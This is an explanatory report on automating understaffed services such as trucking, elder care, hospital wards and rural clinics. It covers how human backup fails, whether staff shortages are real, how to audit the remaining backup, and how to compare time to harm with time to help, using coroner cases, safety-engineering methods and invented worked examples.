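# Automating understaffed services when no human backup remains

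## What human backup does and how automation comes to run without it

Human backup means the people who can take over a task when the machine doing it fails. They must be able to notice the failure, do the work, and get there in time. Factories and airlines have relied on such people for as long as they have had automatic controls. Backup is weakest in services that adopt artificial intelligence because they cannot hire, such as a haulage firm without enough drivers or a rural clinic without a doctor. The staff shortage that leads them to automate also leaves fewer people to take over. Anyone planning such a service needs to know what a backup must be able to do and how an organisation can lack one without realising it.

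### One broken alarm

Anoush Summers, who was 77, frail and prone to falls, lived alone in Hackney, east London. Carers came twice a day, and she had a wrist alarm to call for help between visits. On 6 January 2024 someone reported that the alarm did not work, but nobody repaired or replaced it. She fell some time after 4:45 pm on 11 January, and a carer found her at nine the next morning. She died in hospital of hypothermia two days later. In *Anoush Summers* (2024), the assistant coroner, Buckett, found that the lack of a working alarm probably contributed to her death. Coroners in England and Wales must write public reports like this one when an inquest reveals a risk of further deaths.

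In an invented version of this case, a care assistant is sleeping in the next room. The alarm still doesn't work and Summers still falls, but the assistant hears her, or finds her when looking in at ten o'clock, gets her warm and calls an ambulance. In the morning somebody follows up on the repair.

A wrist alarm is among the simplest forms of automation, and the case involved no AI. The two versions differ in how time to harm compares with time to help. Time to harm is how long after a failure someone is injured or loses the chance of effective treatment. Time to help is how long a capable person takes to learn of the failure and act on it. For Summers, time to help was as much as sixteen hours, and time to harm from the cold was shorter. With an assistant in the next room, time to help would have been minutes, or at worst a few hours.

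### What a backup needs in order to work

A person is a working backup only if they notice the failure, have the skill to do the task, have enough time to do it, and can reach the place or the controls. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others still seem to be met.

Many machines keep running as they fail, which usually makes the failure harder to notice than a complete stop. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes how a bank's model can keep returning answers on time and in the expected format while the answers get steadily worse, because its cases no longer resemble the ones it learned from. Monitoring that checks only whether the model responds will miss this silent failure. People can also miss a problem when they are close to the evidence. Nicholas Markham died in April 2024 in the care of a mental health service where staff had relied overnight on Oxevision, a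 contactless camera system, instead of face-to-face checks. Their last entry recorded him as asleep when he was already dead, according to *A long wait for answers*, an account from the family's side by the law firm Ison Harrison. The coroner concluded that earlier help would not have saved him, so the case bears on whether staff noticed, not on why he died. Even in intensive care, with nurses a few steps away, a patient died after staff turned off the alarms following an operation and did not turn them back on, according to *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a 2026 review.

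A fully staffed rota can still lack a necessary skill. Alan Peet was quadriplegic and had a tracheostomy, a breathing tube through an opening in the neck. On the day in July 2025 when he went to hospital, both units of his nursing home had a registered nurse, but the nurse with tracheostomy training had chosen to work on the other unit. That left three tracheostomy patients with a nurse who had no such training. Mutch (2025), in *Alan Peet*, raised this as a danger to future residents but did not name it as a cause of his death. The same gap occurs in the care of children who depend on ventilators at home. Nawaz, Page and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of paediatric long-term ventilation incidents in the community*, reviewed 220 incident reports from England and Wales. Faulty equipment and doubts about staff competence were common, and the child came to clear harm in 89 of the reports. These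 reports can't show how often incidents happen, because nobody files a report when nothing goes wrong.

Help came too late for Caroline and Bernard Cleall, although nearly every part of their backup worked. When their house in Croydon caught fire in January 2022, Mrs Cleall pressed the button on her pendant alarm, and the operator sent responders. But she was too far from the main communication unit to explain what was happening, and the operator did not hear the smoke alarm in the room. Nobody called the fire brigade until the responders arrived, according to Collett's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2025). The fire service wanted telecare customers to have, by default, a smoke detector that signals the operator directly, which would have removed the wait for responders to reach the house.

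A backup worker's reach depends partly on distance and partly on access. At Peet's nursing home, the agency nurse on duty had no login for the electronic systems, including the one for medicines. Centre for Care's *On hold* (2025) reports that in Falkirk, Scotland, 1,200 telecare calls in one month either never got to the alarm centre or arrived with poor sound during the move to internet-based phone lines. Access matters more as backup moves further away. When a driverless Waymo car meets an ambiguous road, it calls a remote specialist. In this arrangement, called remote assistance, people at a distance answer a system's questions or guide it, usually with many systems to each person. It works while vehicles get into difficulty one at a time and the data link holds. A common-cause failure, in which one fault such as a power cut or a bad software update disables many systems at once, puts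 every vehicle in the queue together and may cut the link as well.

Organisations miss these gaps because they look for backup in documents. After Summers died, Hackney Council said that its standard agreement had care companies test equipment and report faults, as the BBC reported in *Council warned over broken alarm after woman dies*. But Buckett found that none of the carers had been trained to test wrist alarms, that the last one to see Summers had not read the notes and did not know the alarm was broken, and that there was no clear system for who should report a fault to whom. At another English care home, for many months the company's own audits did not reveal that staff were not following the policy on answering call bells, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Sylvia Prichard*. Shelby's rule for banks is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control."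 A backup that exists in plans or contracts, but that nobody staffs, trains or practises, is a nominal backup.

### How the backup disappears

In some places there was never anyone to take over when an automated system failed. If a clinic in a county with no doctor installs a diagnostic system, for example, the system displaces nobody. Elsewhere, drivers retired or nurses resigned and their posts stayed unfilled, though often still listed on the rota. Sometimes employers removed the backup after automating, by cutting the jobs or no longer training people for a task the machine now did.

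The system should be compared with something different in each of these cases. For the county, the comparison is with no service at all. For the employer with open posts, it is with the overstretched service people have now, and for an employer that cut the jobs itself, it is with the service it used to run. The county comparison is also less favourable to the system than it looks. Before the clinic had its system, a worried patient might have driven three hours to a hospital. If the system wrongly reassures that patient and they stay home, they are worse off than they would have been with no service.

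Removal by automation is the hardest to see because it rarely happens through a single decision. In Shelby's example, a bank uses an AI assistant for customer queries. Losing the assistant is only an inconvenience while the bank's contact centre can absorb the calls, but each round of cuts there makes the assistant harder to do without, even though the assistant itself hasn't changed. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models the firm's incentives mathematically. In each of two periods, a firm decides how much of a task to route through a worker who is assumed to be less productive than the AI when the AI works. Involving the worker reduces output now but builds skill that is useful later if the AI fails, and a worker who changes jobs takes that skill to another employer. This freedom to move makes firms invest less in skill if workers care little about how much a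 job teaches them, but if workers care a lot, firms may compete by offering work that builds skill. The model contains no data from actual firms, but it shows how a sensibly run company can gradually weaken its own backup without anyone intending to.

A service can lose its human backup without anyone losing a job. Oxevision, a camera system for monitoring mental health patients, was meant to supplement physical checks, but at Markham's hospital it replaced them. Hits Radio reported in *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry* that half of England's mental health trusts have used the system. A public inquiry into deaths of patients in Essex is considering whether to recommend interim measures on it. Lawyers for bereaved families say that staff muted or ignored its alerts, while the company behind it counts 1,774 incidents in which it helped staff respond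 to a patient at risk. Both claims can be true, and neither shows how often a nurse skipped a check because the camera was there.

The three histories also overlap. A hospital that cannot fill its posts buys a system, then stops training people for the task the system has taken over. Some years later, it finds that it could not fill the posts even if it had the money, because nobody has learned the work.

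### Why a better machine leaves a less ready person

Keeping workers beside the machine does not solve the problem either. In the classic paper on this problem, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge of University College London wrote about operators in industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who see the operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, that means watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

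Taking over requires skills that fade without use, so a once-experienced operator may be inexperienced after years of monitoring. Later writers call this deskilling, the loss of a person's unaided ability after a machine has done the task for some time. Takeover also calls for more skill than normal operation, because something unusual has usually just happened. Operators need time to learn the state of the process, too. In plants under manual control, they came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone summoned by an alarm has no such preparation and must act on very little information.

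Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, which Summers's carers failed to do. And if the employer installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the person checking those decisions has, in Bainbridge's words, "been given an impossible task".

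These problems get worse as the machine becomes more reliable, because its operator gets less practice and has less reason to pay attention. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators would not have. Services automating now rely in much the same way on their last generation of fully trained drivers and nurses.

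Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, wrote a 2017 tribute that borrows her title, *Ironies of Automation*. He judged her ironies still unresolved after decades of research and a series of accident investigations. In one experiment he cites, operators detected failures better while controlling a system by hand than while monitoring an automatic one. Newer studies have measured the loss of skill directly, in medicine and other fields.

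Automation can make a service safer overall even when its operators lose skill, and Bainbridge does not show otherwise. In an invented example, a machine fails ten times in a thousand tasks and its operator rescues nine of those failures, leaving one harm. A better machine fails once in a thousand tasks, but its operator is out of practice and rescues only one failure in five, leaving an average of 0.8 harms. Harm falls by only a fifth, although the machine fails a tenth as often. With no operator, the better machine causes one harm per thousand tasks, the same as the first machine with its operator.

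### Systems that can stop and systems that must continue

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to have the machine shut itself down where that is easy and cheap. This doesn't work for an aircraft in flight, which somebody or something must keep stable. She argued that a failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

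A safe stop is a state that a system can reach by itself and in which the risk is acceptable until help comes. Vehicle engineers call it a "minimal risk condition". The idea is central to Level 4 on the scale of driving automation published by the engineering society SAE International. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself within set conditions, such as on certain roads and in certain weather, and must reach a safe stop without a human if it can no longer continue. At Level 3, a person has to be ready to take the wheel on request, so Level 4 is the lowest level at which a truck can run without a driver on board. People still have to come and move the truck after a safe stop, because a truck on the shoulder of a motorway at night is a hazard, and the risk grows with every hour it stays there.

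Breathing support cannot be stopped safely. On 28 April 2025 a power failure cut electricity across mainland Spain and Portugal for ten hours or more, according to *Blackout in Spain*, a study of its effect on emergency medical services. A 46-year-old woman in Alzira who depended on an electric respirator died about half an hour after the blackout began, according to a radio report cited in La Voz's *Apagón histórico en España*. In Taboadela, in the north-west, three members of one family died of carbon monoxide poisoning from the generator they had used to power a respirator. A home respirator needs a backup already in the house and someone there who knows how to use it safely.

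Much of medicine and care falls between the truck and the respirator. A stop there should be judged by what happens to the person, though it is easy to consider only the machine. For example, a diagnostic program may decline a case it judges to be beyond its competence, which researchers call abstention. The software stops cleanly but the illness continues, so the patient is safe only if someone else can take the case within the time to harm.

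Reliability is the probability that a system does its task correctly over a stated period or number of uses, while availability is the share of time it is running. Availability equals the average time between breakdowns divided by the sum of that time and the average repair time. A machine that breaks down every 1,000 hours and takes four hours to fix is available 99.6 percent of the time. If the technician takes five days to arrive, availability drops to 89 percent. A staff shortage can therefore lower availability without any change in the equipment. A system can also be highly available but unreliable, like the credit-scoring model that Shelby describes as "continuously available and continuously wrong". A safe stop gives up some availability to avoid acting wrongly, which makes sense for a truck but can kill a patient on a ventilator.

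### Four services

In trucking, automation replaces a driver who also dealt with whatever went wrong on the road. When something does, the vehicle can usually stop, and the backup is then a remote assistant and whoever can drive out to the truck.

Elder care, in care homes and in people's own homes, uses alarms, sensors and cameras so that a few carers can look after many people. When these devices fail, there is usually no alert, and the person may be unable to call anyone.

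Hospital wards still have nurses, but software is taking over more of the monitoring and recording. Each nurse covers many patients, so the most likely gaps are in noticing problems and having time to deal with them.

In rural medicine, AI may read a scan or advise a health worker who has no doctor to ask. The nearest person with the skill to catch its mistakes may be hours away by road.

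## Checking whether workers are really missing and what backup is left

All four services say they are automating because they cannot find staff. A planner should check this first, because the reason for the shortage also determines who could take over when the system fails. If a haulage firm pays too little to keep its drivers, there are still plenty of people nearby who can drive a truck, and it could pay some of them to be on call. But a county that has advertised for a doctor for six years without success has no doctor to put on call.

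### Four tests of a shortage

Employers usually call it a shortage when they have posts they cannot fill. Economists use the word more narrowly, for when employers want more workers than are willing to do the job at the current wage, and the wage has not yet risen enough to close the gap. A count of vacancies fits both meanings, so it needs to be compared with changes in pay. If posts stay empty while pay rises faster than in similar jobs, employers are bidding for people who are hard to find. If pay lags behind instead, employers have not yet tried the usual remedy of offering more.

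Turnover can produce vacancies without any lack of workers. A firm with 100 posts that loses 90 people a year must hire 90 to keep the same number of staff, so it will always be advertising, even if every qualified person in the region already works for it or for a rival.

The next step is to compare the number of people who hold a licence with the number working in the field. A large gap means that qualified people exist but something about the job keeps them away. Barriers to entry show how quickly better pay could bring in new workers, which can take anywhere from weeks to most of a decade, depending on the job.

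### Truck drivers

The American Trucking Associations (ATA), the main US trade body, has warned of a driver shortage since at least 1987. It put the shortage at roughly 78,000 drivers in October 2022, according to Lockridge's *ATA* (2022). That is about 2 percent of the 3.6 million professional drivers that the association's president, Spear (2026), reported in Senate testimony.

The most thorough check is a chapter of *Driver Retention and Turnover in Long-Distance Trucking* (2024), a report by a National Academies committee, requested by Congress. The ATA does not publish its methods, so the committee could not examine its estimates directly and instead looked for signs of a lasting shortage. Training for the licence takes six or seven weeks, so higher pay should bring in new drivers within months. Hourly pay in long-distance truckload haulage, where one customer's freight fills the trailer,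 stayed below hourly pay in house building from 2006 to 2024. These figures cover all employees, not only drivers, and drivers may earn more over a year than house builders because they work such long hours. Freight rates rose and fell in cycles instead of staying high. The committee called claims of a long-term shortage "spurious".

The committee found very high turnover instead. From 1996 to early 2023, large truckload carriers lost drivers at an average rate of 92.7 percent a year. The rate was 11.8 percent at carriers that combine small shipments and run between their own terminals. Their drivers also cover long distances, but they have more regular schedules and get home more often. Truckload carriers compete almost entirely on price, and the committee concluded that constantly replacing drivers can cost them less than keeping them. J.B. Hunt tried to keep its drivers in 1997, raising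 pay per mile by 35 percent and hiring only experienced drivers. Turnover and crash rates both fell by about half, but within five years the company had gone back to its old starting rates.

The ATA disputed the committee's conclusion, according to CCJ's *ATA contests new report questioning existence of driver shortage*. It changed its position a year later. Overdrive's *DOT's Duffy killed the 'driver shortage' narrative* (2025) reports that Spear told the ATA's 2025 conference, "We don't lack people with CDLs" (commercial driver's licences), and said the industry lacked drivers who met its standards. Torc's *Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025), a fact sheet from a driverless-truck developer, still lists the ATA's 2019 and 2021 shortage reports among its sources, so it is worth checking the date of the shortage figure in a supplier's business case.

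In February 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety, restricted the licences that states issue to drivers domiciled abroad. FMCSA (2026) estimated that about 194,000 of the 200,000 holders would leave the market over up to five years, as their licences came up for renewal. It expected no shortage, because a freight downturn that began in 2022 had left experienced drivers who still held licences idle or underused. It also argued that an industry with average turnover of 48 percent is used to replacing people. This second argument is weaker, because much turnover is drivers moving between carriers, which doesn't change the total number of drivers, whereas the rule reduces it.

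Enforcement has removed others more quickly. By May 2026 the government had revoked more than 28,000 licences and struck more than 6,800 training providers off its register, according to FMCSA's *Secretary Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering for American Truckers* (2026). In December the campaign against improperly licensed drivers had led to 5,188 arrests (Garner-Bunch, *Federal CDL crackdown nets more than 5,000 arrests*, 2026). Closing schools that trained drivers badly may improve safety, but the six-week route into the job only works if there are enough good schools to take the applicants.

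Rising driver pay, a sign of shortage that was missing in 2024, has now appeared. In June 2026 fleets expected to raise driver pay, according to FleetOwner's *Driver pay is rising on fleet executives' watch lists* (2026). By October, Lockridge's *Why Hiring Truck Drivers Is Getting Harder* (2026) described a shrinking pool of drivers and renewed competition on pay. Fong (2026), in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*, infers a new shortage from rising wages, high prices for one-off loads and the number of contracted loads that carriers turn down, and attributes it mainly to lost drivers and trucks. Abbott (2026) reports in *Capacity crunch* that demand was also recovering.

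The driver shortage of 2026 is real, but it is recent and largely the result of policy. *Trump Administration Looks to Put More Veterans Behind the Wheel* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the government is also trying to add drivers by recruiting veterans and simplifying their licensing. A fleet that would not have bought driverless trucks in 2024 should be wary of buying them based on this year's labour market. If it does buy them, it can still find licensed people to act as backup, provided it pays them to stay available and in practice.

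### Nurses, care workers and rural doctors

Training times differ widely between these jobs. US federal rules require at least 75 hours of training for a nursing home aide. A registered nurse needs two to four years of study and must pass a licensing examination. A family doctor needs four years of medical school after college, then at least three years of supervised hospital and clinic work. Better pay can therefore bring in new aides within weeks, but training a new family doctor takes at least seven years after college.

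Care work in the United States looks more like trucking than like medicine. Home health and personal care aides earned a median of about $17 an hour in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Vehicle cleaners earned $18.56 in FMCSA's table of what former truck drivers might earn in other jobs. Care work requires little training and pays poorly, so the obvious explanation for empty posts is that the job is unattractive. But a care home often cannot raise wages on its own, because Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for much long-term care at rates that the states set.

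The evidence for a lasting shortage is stronger in Japan. Its working-age population has been shrinking since the 1990s, while the number of very old people is growing. In 2024 the health ministry estimated that the country would need 2.72 million care workers in the 2040 fiscal year, up from the 2.15 million it had in 2022. That is 570,000 more workers, but the estimate is not a forecast of how many jobs will go unfilled. The government also sets the fees that care providers receive, so it strongly influences the wages they can offer. Even so, with fewer workers each year, Japan cannot fill the posts in every understaffed service just by raising pay.

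Nursing is harder to classify. Axios' *Labor shortages plague high-stakes industries*, from 2023, sorts shortages into those caused by pay, by working conditions and by scarce skills, and puts nursing in the last group. Nurses do need long training, but a licensed nurse who left the wards because of the workload still has the skills. A hospital should compare the number of licensed nurses on its region's register with the number working in nursing, and ask nurses who have left its staff what would bring them back. In 2024 the US Health Resources and Services Administration projected that the supply of registered nurses would fall about 6 percent short of demand in 2037, but 13 percent short outside metropolitan areas. A national average can therefore hide a serious local shortage, or be used to claim one where none exists.

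Rural medicine has the strongest case for a real shortage on every test except, perhaps, the count of licences. About a fifth of Americans live in rural areas, but only about a tenth of doctors practise there. Medicare, the insurance programme for older people, pays for most specialist training and has largely capped the number of places it funds since 1997. Higher pay in one county therefore mostly draws a doctor away from another. Few people will take a job as the only practitioner, always on call, at any salary a small clinic could offer.

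### Whether automation is the only option

The case for automating starts from population figures. If there are fewer people of working age for each older person, higher pay in elder care draws workers from hospitals, schools or farms, which only moves the shortage. Frazier, in *Plugging gaps with AI*, concludes that "augmenting human labor is the only option" and asks people to stop arguing about whether to use AI and start working out how. Delay also does harm, because thin staffing hurts patients and residents now, and a care home manager cannot quickly change the birth rate or the state's payment rates.

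Critics, however, can point to J.B. Hunt, whose pay raise worked, and to the decades in which truckload carriers reported a shortage while paying less than builders. Workers gain from scarcity because it forces employers to improve jobs, and Fong sees it as an opportunity for truck drivers to organise. An employer that automates while workers are scarce escapes that pressure and may lose the people who would have been its backup. Several commenters on the licence rule told FMCSA that large carriers had promoted the idea of a shortage to justify hiring foreign drivers at lower wages. On this view, automation would be the next way to avoid raising pay.

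The two sides are often talking about different jobs. The argument from population is strong for Japanese care and for rural doctors, but weak for American trucking before 2026. People also tend to conclude more from it than it supports. Frazier's own example is Japan, where robots complement care workers in short-staffed homes, which is an argument for adding robots while keeping human staff on site. Spear likewise told senators that automated trucks would mean "an evolution—not an elimination" of the driver's job.

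For a planner, three choices follow:

- Where pay or conditions explain the vacancies and training is short, hire first. A system may still be worth having, but today's overstretched service is then not the only thing to compare it with.
- Where training takes years but some qualified staff remain, do both. Let the system take over routine work, and spend part of the saving on keeping those staff and training their successors.
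- Where nobody is available and nobody will be for years, automation may be the best choice left. It must then be safe without a local person to rescue it, because no wage would bring one in time.

### Auditing the backup

The existence of qualified people does not show that any of them would come. Shelby's rule is that a documented fallback without resources is not a control. He supports it by sorting AI systems according to what would happen without them. A system is "substitutable" if the firm could switch to another model or supplier in reasonable time. It is "degradable" if the firm could fall back on something simpler, such as manual work, without a disruption longer than it has decided it can tolerate. It is "irreducible" if the service would fail without it.

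Human workers count as a fallback only while their positions are filled and they are competent and in practice. If the firm has dismantled the manual process or let it decay, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" and reclassifies the system as irreducible, whatever the firm's records show. In one of his examples, a bank replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a learned model and discards the rules, so it has nothing to return to. He suggests that the bank consider maintaining the old rules. Where no fallback is possible, the board should know, and the firm should plan how to leave the supplier.

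His examples are invented, and he does not say how often people must practise. The rule also applies to clinics and care homes, except that they cannot choose how much disruption to tolerate, as a bank does. Their limit depends on how soon a disruption would harm a patient.

The auditor applies the rule to each task, starting with a list of everything the worker did, including what nobody wrote down. For example, truck drivers set out warning triangles behind a broken-down trailer, and a carer changing the sheets notices that a resident has stopped drinking. Job descriptions are a poor guide, so the auditor follows someone through a night shift and asks former staff and families what they relied on.

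One way to check what backup is left is to list, for each task, the name of the person who would do it at three in the morning on a public holiday. A department or telephone number is not enough. The same name beside several tasks is a problem, since one nurse cannot cover three emergencies at once. So is a helper who depends on the same power supply or phone mast as the system, because one outage could affect both.

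Testers should then phone them at that hour, without warning, from the place where the failure would happen. They should arrange any call to an emergency line with its supervisor so that it does not delay a real patient. They should measure how long it takes to get help, not just how long it takes somebody to answer. One good night is weak evidence, because even if ten test calls in a row succeed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as one in four.

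The last check is a drill. On a quiet shift, with extra staff standing by, managers switch the system off and have the named people do the work using their own keys and logins. To test for silent failure, they leave the system running, plant a wrong answer in a made-up case and see who catches it.

### An audit of an imaginary clinic

Suppose a clinic that is a two-hour drive from the nearest hospital lost its only doctor last year and now has a nurse only by day. The clinic plans to use one program to read heart traces and another to answer the phone at night and tell callers whether they need urgent care. An auditor interviews the nurse, the receptionist and the former doctor, lists eight tasks, and starts phoning at 3:05 a.m. on 1 January. For the last two, the auditor plants a wrong reassurance in a test call to the night line and asks a volunteer to miss a weekly appointment.

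Only two tasks have a real backup, and one of those is a favour from the receptionist's husband that isn't in any plan. The clinic should ask whether he is willing to be on the list. Renewing an expired login would give the heart-trace program a real backup at almost no cost, though a second drill would need to confirm this. The night line is a bigger problem because nobody can replace it fast enough, and nobody would notice if its advice were wrong. The clinic could start by running it only in the daytime, with the nurse listening in.

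| Task | Who the plan names | What happened | Needed within | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat a severe asthma attack | Clinic nurse | Arrived in 14 minutes and set up the oxygen unaided | 30 minutes | Real |
| Keep insulin and vaccines cold in a power cut | Nobody | Receptionist's husband brought a generator in 25 minutes | 4 hours | Real, but unwritten |
| Read a heart trace that the program declines | Hospital cardiologist | Answered in 6 minutes but could not see the trace, because the clinic's login had expired | 15 minutes | Nominal |
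| Decide whether a night caller needs urgent care | Regional doctors' line | Answered after 41 minutes | 10 minutes | Nominal |
| Check a risky prescription | Pharmacist on a 24-hour contract | Voicemail; called back at 8:40 a.m. | 2 hours | Nominal |
| Act on a dangerous blood result | The former doctor | Answered at once, but has retired and given up the licence | 1 hour | Nominal |
| Notice that the night line is giving bad advice | Nobody; the supplier checks only that the line is running | Nobody had caught the planted error a week later | Before the caller acts on it | Absent |
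| Check on a regular patient who misses an appointment | Nobody | Nobody called or visited | 1 day | Absent |

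## Tracing what happens when the system fails and nobody steps in

The audit of the imaginary clinic found six tasks without a working backup. To learn which of those gaps would hurt the most people, a planner has to trace each failure until it harms someone or someone prevents the harm. Engineers do this with an event tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches wherever events could go more than one way, with a probability on each branch.

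### An event tree for one year

Suppose a hospital program decides 100,000 times a year whether a patient's readings call for a nurse, and one in every 1,000 decisions is dangerously wrong, which makes 100 dangerous errors a year. The table applies the four conditions for a working backup to the same 100 errors in three cases: a rested nurse on a manageable ward, an exhausted nurse with too many patients, and an empty nurses' station. The numbers are invented.

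| Errors remaining after each step | Rested nurse | Exhausted nurse | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nurse notices | 95 | 50 | 0 |
| Nurse also knows what to do | 94 | 48 | 0 |
| Nurse is also free to do it | 92 | 35 | 0 |
| Nurse also arrives in time, so corrects the error | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| **Errors that get through** | **10** | **70** | **100** |

If the hospital loses the rested nurse, ten times as many errors get through. If it loses the exhausted one, the number rises by 43 percent, from 70 to 100. The harm from losing a backup depends on how many errors that backup was catching. For any service, the number of errors that get through is the number of decisions times the error rate times the share of errors the backup misses.

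A wrong guess about that share can mislead a manager in either direction. A manager who assumes the exhausted nurse catches nine errors in ten will expect 10 a year to reach patients, when 70 do. One who compares an empty station with a rested nurse the hospital cannot hire will overstate the harm automation does.

Across the branches, the exhausted nurse fails to notice 50 errors and is too busy to deal with another 13, but lack of skill accounts for only two. A clearer alarm or a second person on the shift could therefore help this ward a lot, while more training would do little.

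A fuller tree would add a branch for errors that do no harm because the patient recovers anyway. Nurses may be better at catching the most serious errors, since very sick patients often look ill. If so, counting all errors alike would understate the harm of removing the nurse.

### How much credit a trained person earns

Few hospitals or haulage firms know what share of errors their staff catch. Chemical plants have had to estimate it because they often rely on an operator to respond to an alarm before a tank overflows or a reactor overheats. In a method called layer of protection analysis, engineers list the separate safeguards against an accident and estimate how often each would fail when needed. More reliable safeguards earn more "credit".

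According to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the usual assumption is that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a site may be able to claim one in 100, but no better. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* similarly allows a site to count an alarm with an operator's response as reducing risk by a factor of up to ten. A site that claims more must meet the standards for a full safety instrumented system, the kind of equipment that shuts a plant down automatically.

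The rested nurse in the event tree therefore performs as well as engineers usually assume a trained operator will. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, accept the one-in-ten figure without further calculation only under four conditions. The operator must have at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act, must have explicit instructions, must be able to do the job alone, and must be able to see whether the action is working. Everyone who might be on duty needs training, including those who cover for illness and holidays, and the site must check that they can respond in time.

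They give no credit for diagnosing a new kind of fault. This is a serious limit for an automated service because, as Bainbridge observed, such a service leaves people the cases its designers could not automate.

Three companies, in the United States, Canada and Malaysia, ran 98 drills between them to test their operators. A supervisor handed an operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. Every operator acted correctly, and average response times were two to seven minutes when operators had 10 to 30 minutes to respond. But the supervisor had already drawn their attention to the alarm, so the drills could not measure how often operators would miss a real one.

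Fatigue can make an operator too unreliable to count as a safeguard. The method that Bridges and colleagues use starts from an error rate of 0.0008, the lowest they consider possible, and multiplies it by penalties for poor conditions and by a practice factor. If an operator practises or performs the response n times a year, the practice factor is (250 ÷ n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n ÷ 1,000)². For someone who practises once a year, it is about 27, which gives a failure rate of about 2.2 percent if everything else is ideal. Working 12-hour days or 60-hour weeks multiplies that rate by five, to 11 percent. The method gives no credit to an operator who fails more than 10 percent of the time, so this operator no longer counts as a safeguard. At more than 80 hours a week, the penalty is 20 and the operator fails 44 percent of the time.

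Practising every month would bring the 60-hour worker back down to about 2.5 percent, although an understaffed service has little time for drills. These results are less exact than they look, because the penalties come largely from a method for nuclear plants, which the consultancy that employs Bridges and colleagues adjusted using its own data. Still, long hours are normal in understaffed services, and even a rough calculation like this is reason enough for planners not to assume that a tired worker catches nine errors in ten.

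A safeguard can also be credited only if it is independent of whatever failed. Bridges and colleagues do not count on operators to correct their own mistakes, since the tiredness or confusion that caused them may persist. *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) extends this to the operator's whole team and its supervisors, because people who work together come to trust one another and stop checking. HSE (2016) refuses credit if the operator relies on the same sensor as the control system or has other demands on their time. On a hospital ward, this would rule out counting a nurse as a safeguard if they learn about patients only from the program's dashboard or have twelve patients to look after.

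All these figures are for control rooms, where an alarm tells a trained person that something specific is wrong. A good nurse may notice grey skin that no sensor measures, and a care assistant may have no alarm to respond to. Someone planning a clinic or care home should therefore rely on nine in ten only if staff achieve it in drills.

### Time to harm against time to help

Even a skilled backup fails if the harm happens before they can act. Bridges and colleagues divide an operator's response into detecting the problem, deciding what to do and doing it, all of which must fit within the time available. They prefer to allow no more than half the time the process would take to reach an accident, which leaves a margin for delay. They cite figures from nuclear control rooms in which operators had a 90 percent chance of a correct diagnosis after 10 minutes and a 99 percent chance after 40.

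An unstaffed service usually loses the most time detecting a problem. If a worker discovers problems only on rounds every four hours, the planner has to allow four hours for detection alone. Brabazon and Conlin (2001), in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations*, developed a test for such delays after HSE noticed that chemical sites were cutting their operating teams. The assessor compares the longest time the operator is away from the control room with the shortest time in which a problem could become unrecoverable. If the absence could last longer, the arrangement fails unless the site can justify it, for example with a reliable pager.

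The assessor also asks what happens if the operator is held up or falls while away. A care home with one assistant on duty at night should ask the same, because nobody would be looking for the assistant either. The method flags arrangements with too few people but does not calculate how many a site needs, and a site that fails the test does not always have to hire more.

The table applies the comparison to four failures. The times are rough and would vary from case to case.

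| Failure | Time to harm | Time to help with a capable worker there | Time to help with nobody there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless truck stops on the shoulder | Could be any moment, and the risk adds up with every hour | Minutes, to put out warning triangles | An hour or more for a crew to drive out |
| A care home resident falls and cannot get up | Hours, or less if they are cold or bleeding | Minutes | Until the next round or visit |
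| A program renews a weekly arthritis drug, methotrexate, as a daily dose | About a week or two | Minutes, when a pharmacist reads the prescription | Until the next blood test, perhaps months later |
| A program rates a patient with septic shock as low-risk | The risk of death rises by the hour | Under an hour, if a nurse sees the patient getting worse | Until a relative seeks help, plus the journey |

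Another vehicle could hit the truck in the first minute, so no response time is short enough to rule out a collision. A crew that arrives in half the time roughly halves the exposure. The resident's harm gets worse with time, because hours on the floor can cause pressure sores and muscle damage even if the fall itself caused no injury.

The wrong prescription leaves the most time to act, but it may still kill the patient. A pharmacist could correct it with one phone call at any point in the first few days. If the pharmacy has also automated its checks, nobody looks at the dose, and the patient takes the tablets as labelled.

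Researchers have measured time to harm best for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. HealthDay's *NEWS2 Scores Can ID Patients With Suspected Sepsis Needing Timely Treatment* (2026) describes a study by Chanu Rhee and colleagues of 71,593 patients treated for suspected infection at nine hospitals. Among patients in shock, when blood pressure falls dangerously low, each extra hour before antibiotics was associated with a rise of 1.5 percentage points in the death rate. The rise was 0.5 points an hour for patients who scored seven or more on NEWS2, an early warning score based mainly on bedside measurements. The researchers found no link between delay and death for patients who scored below seven.

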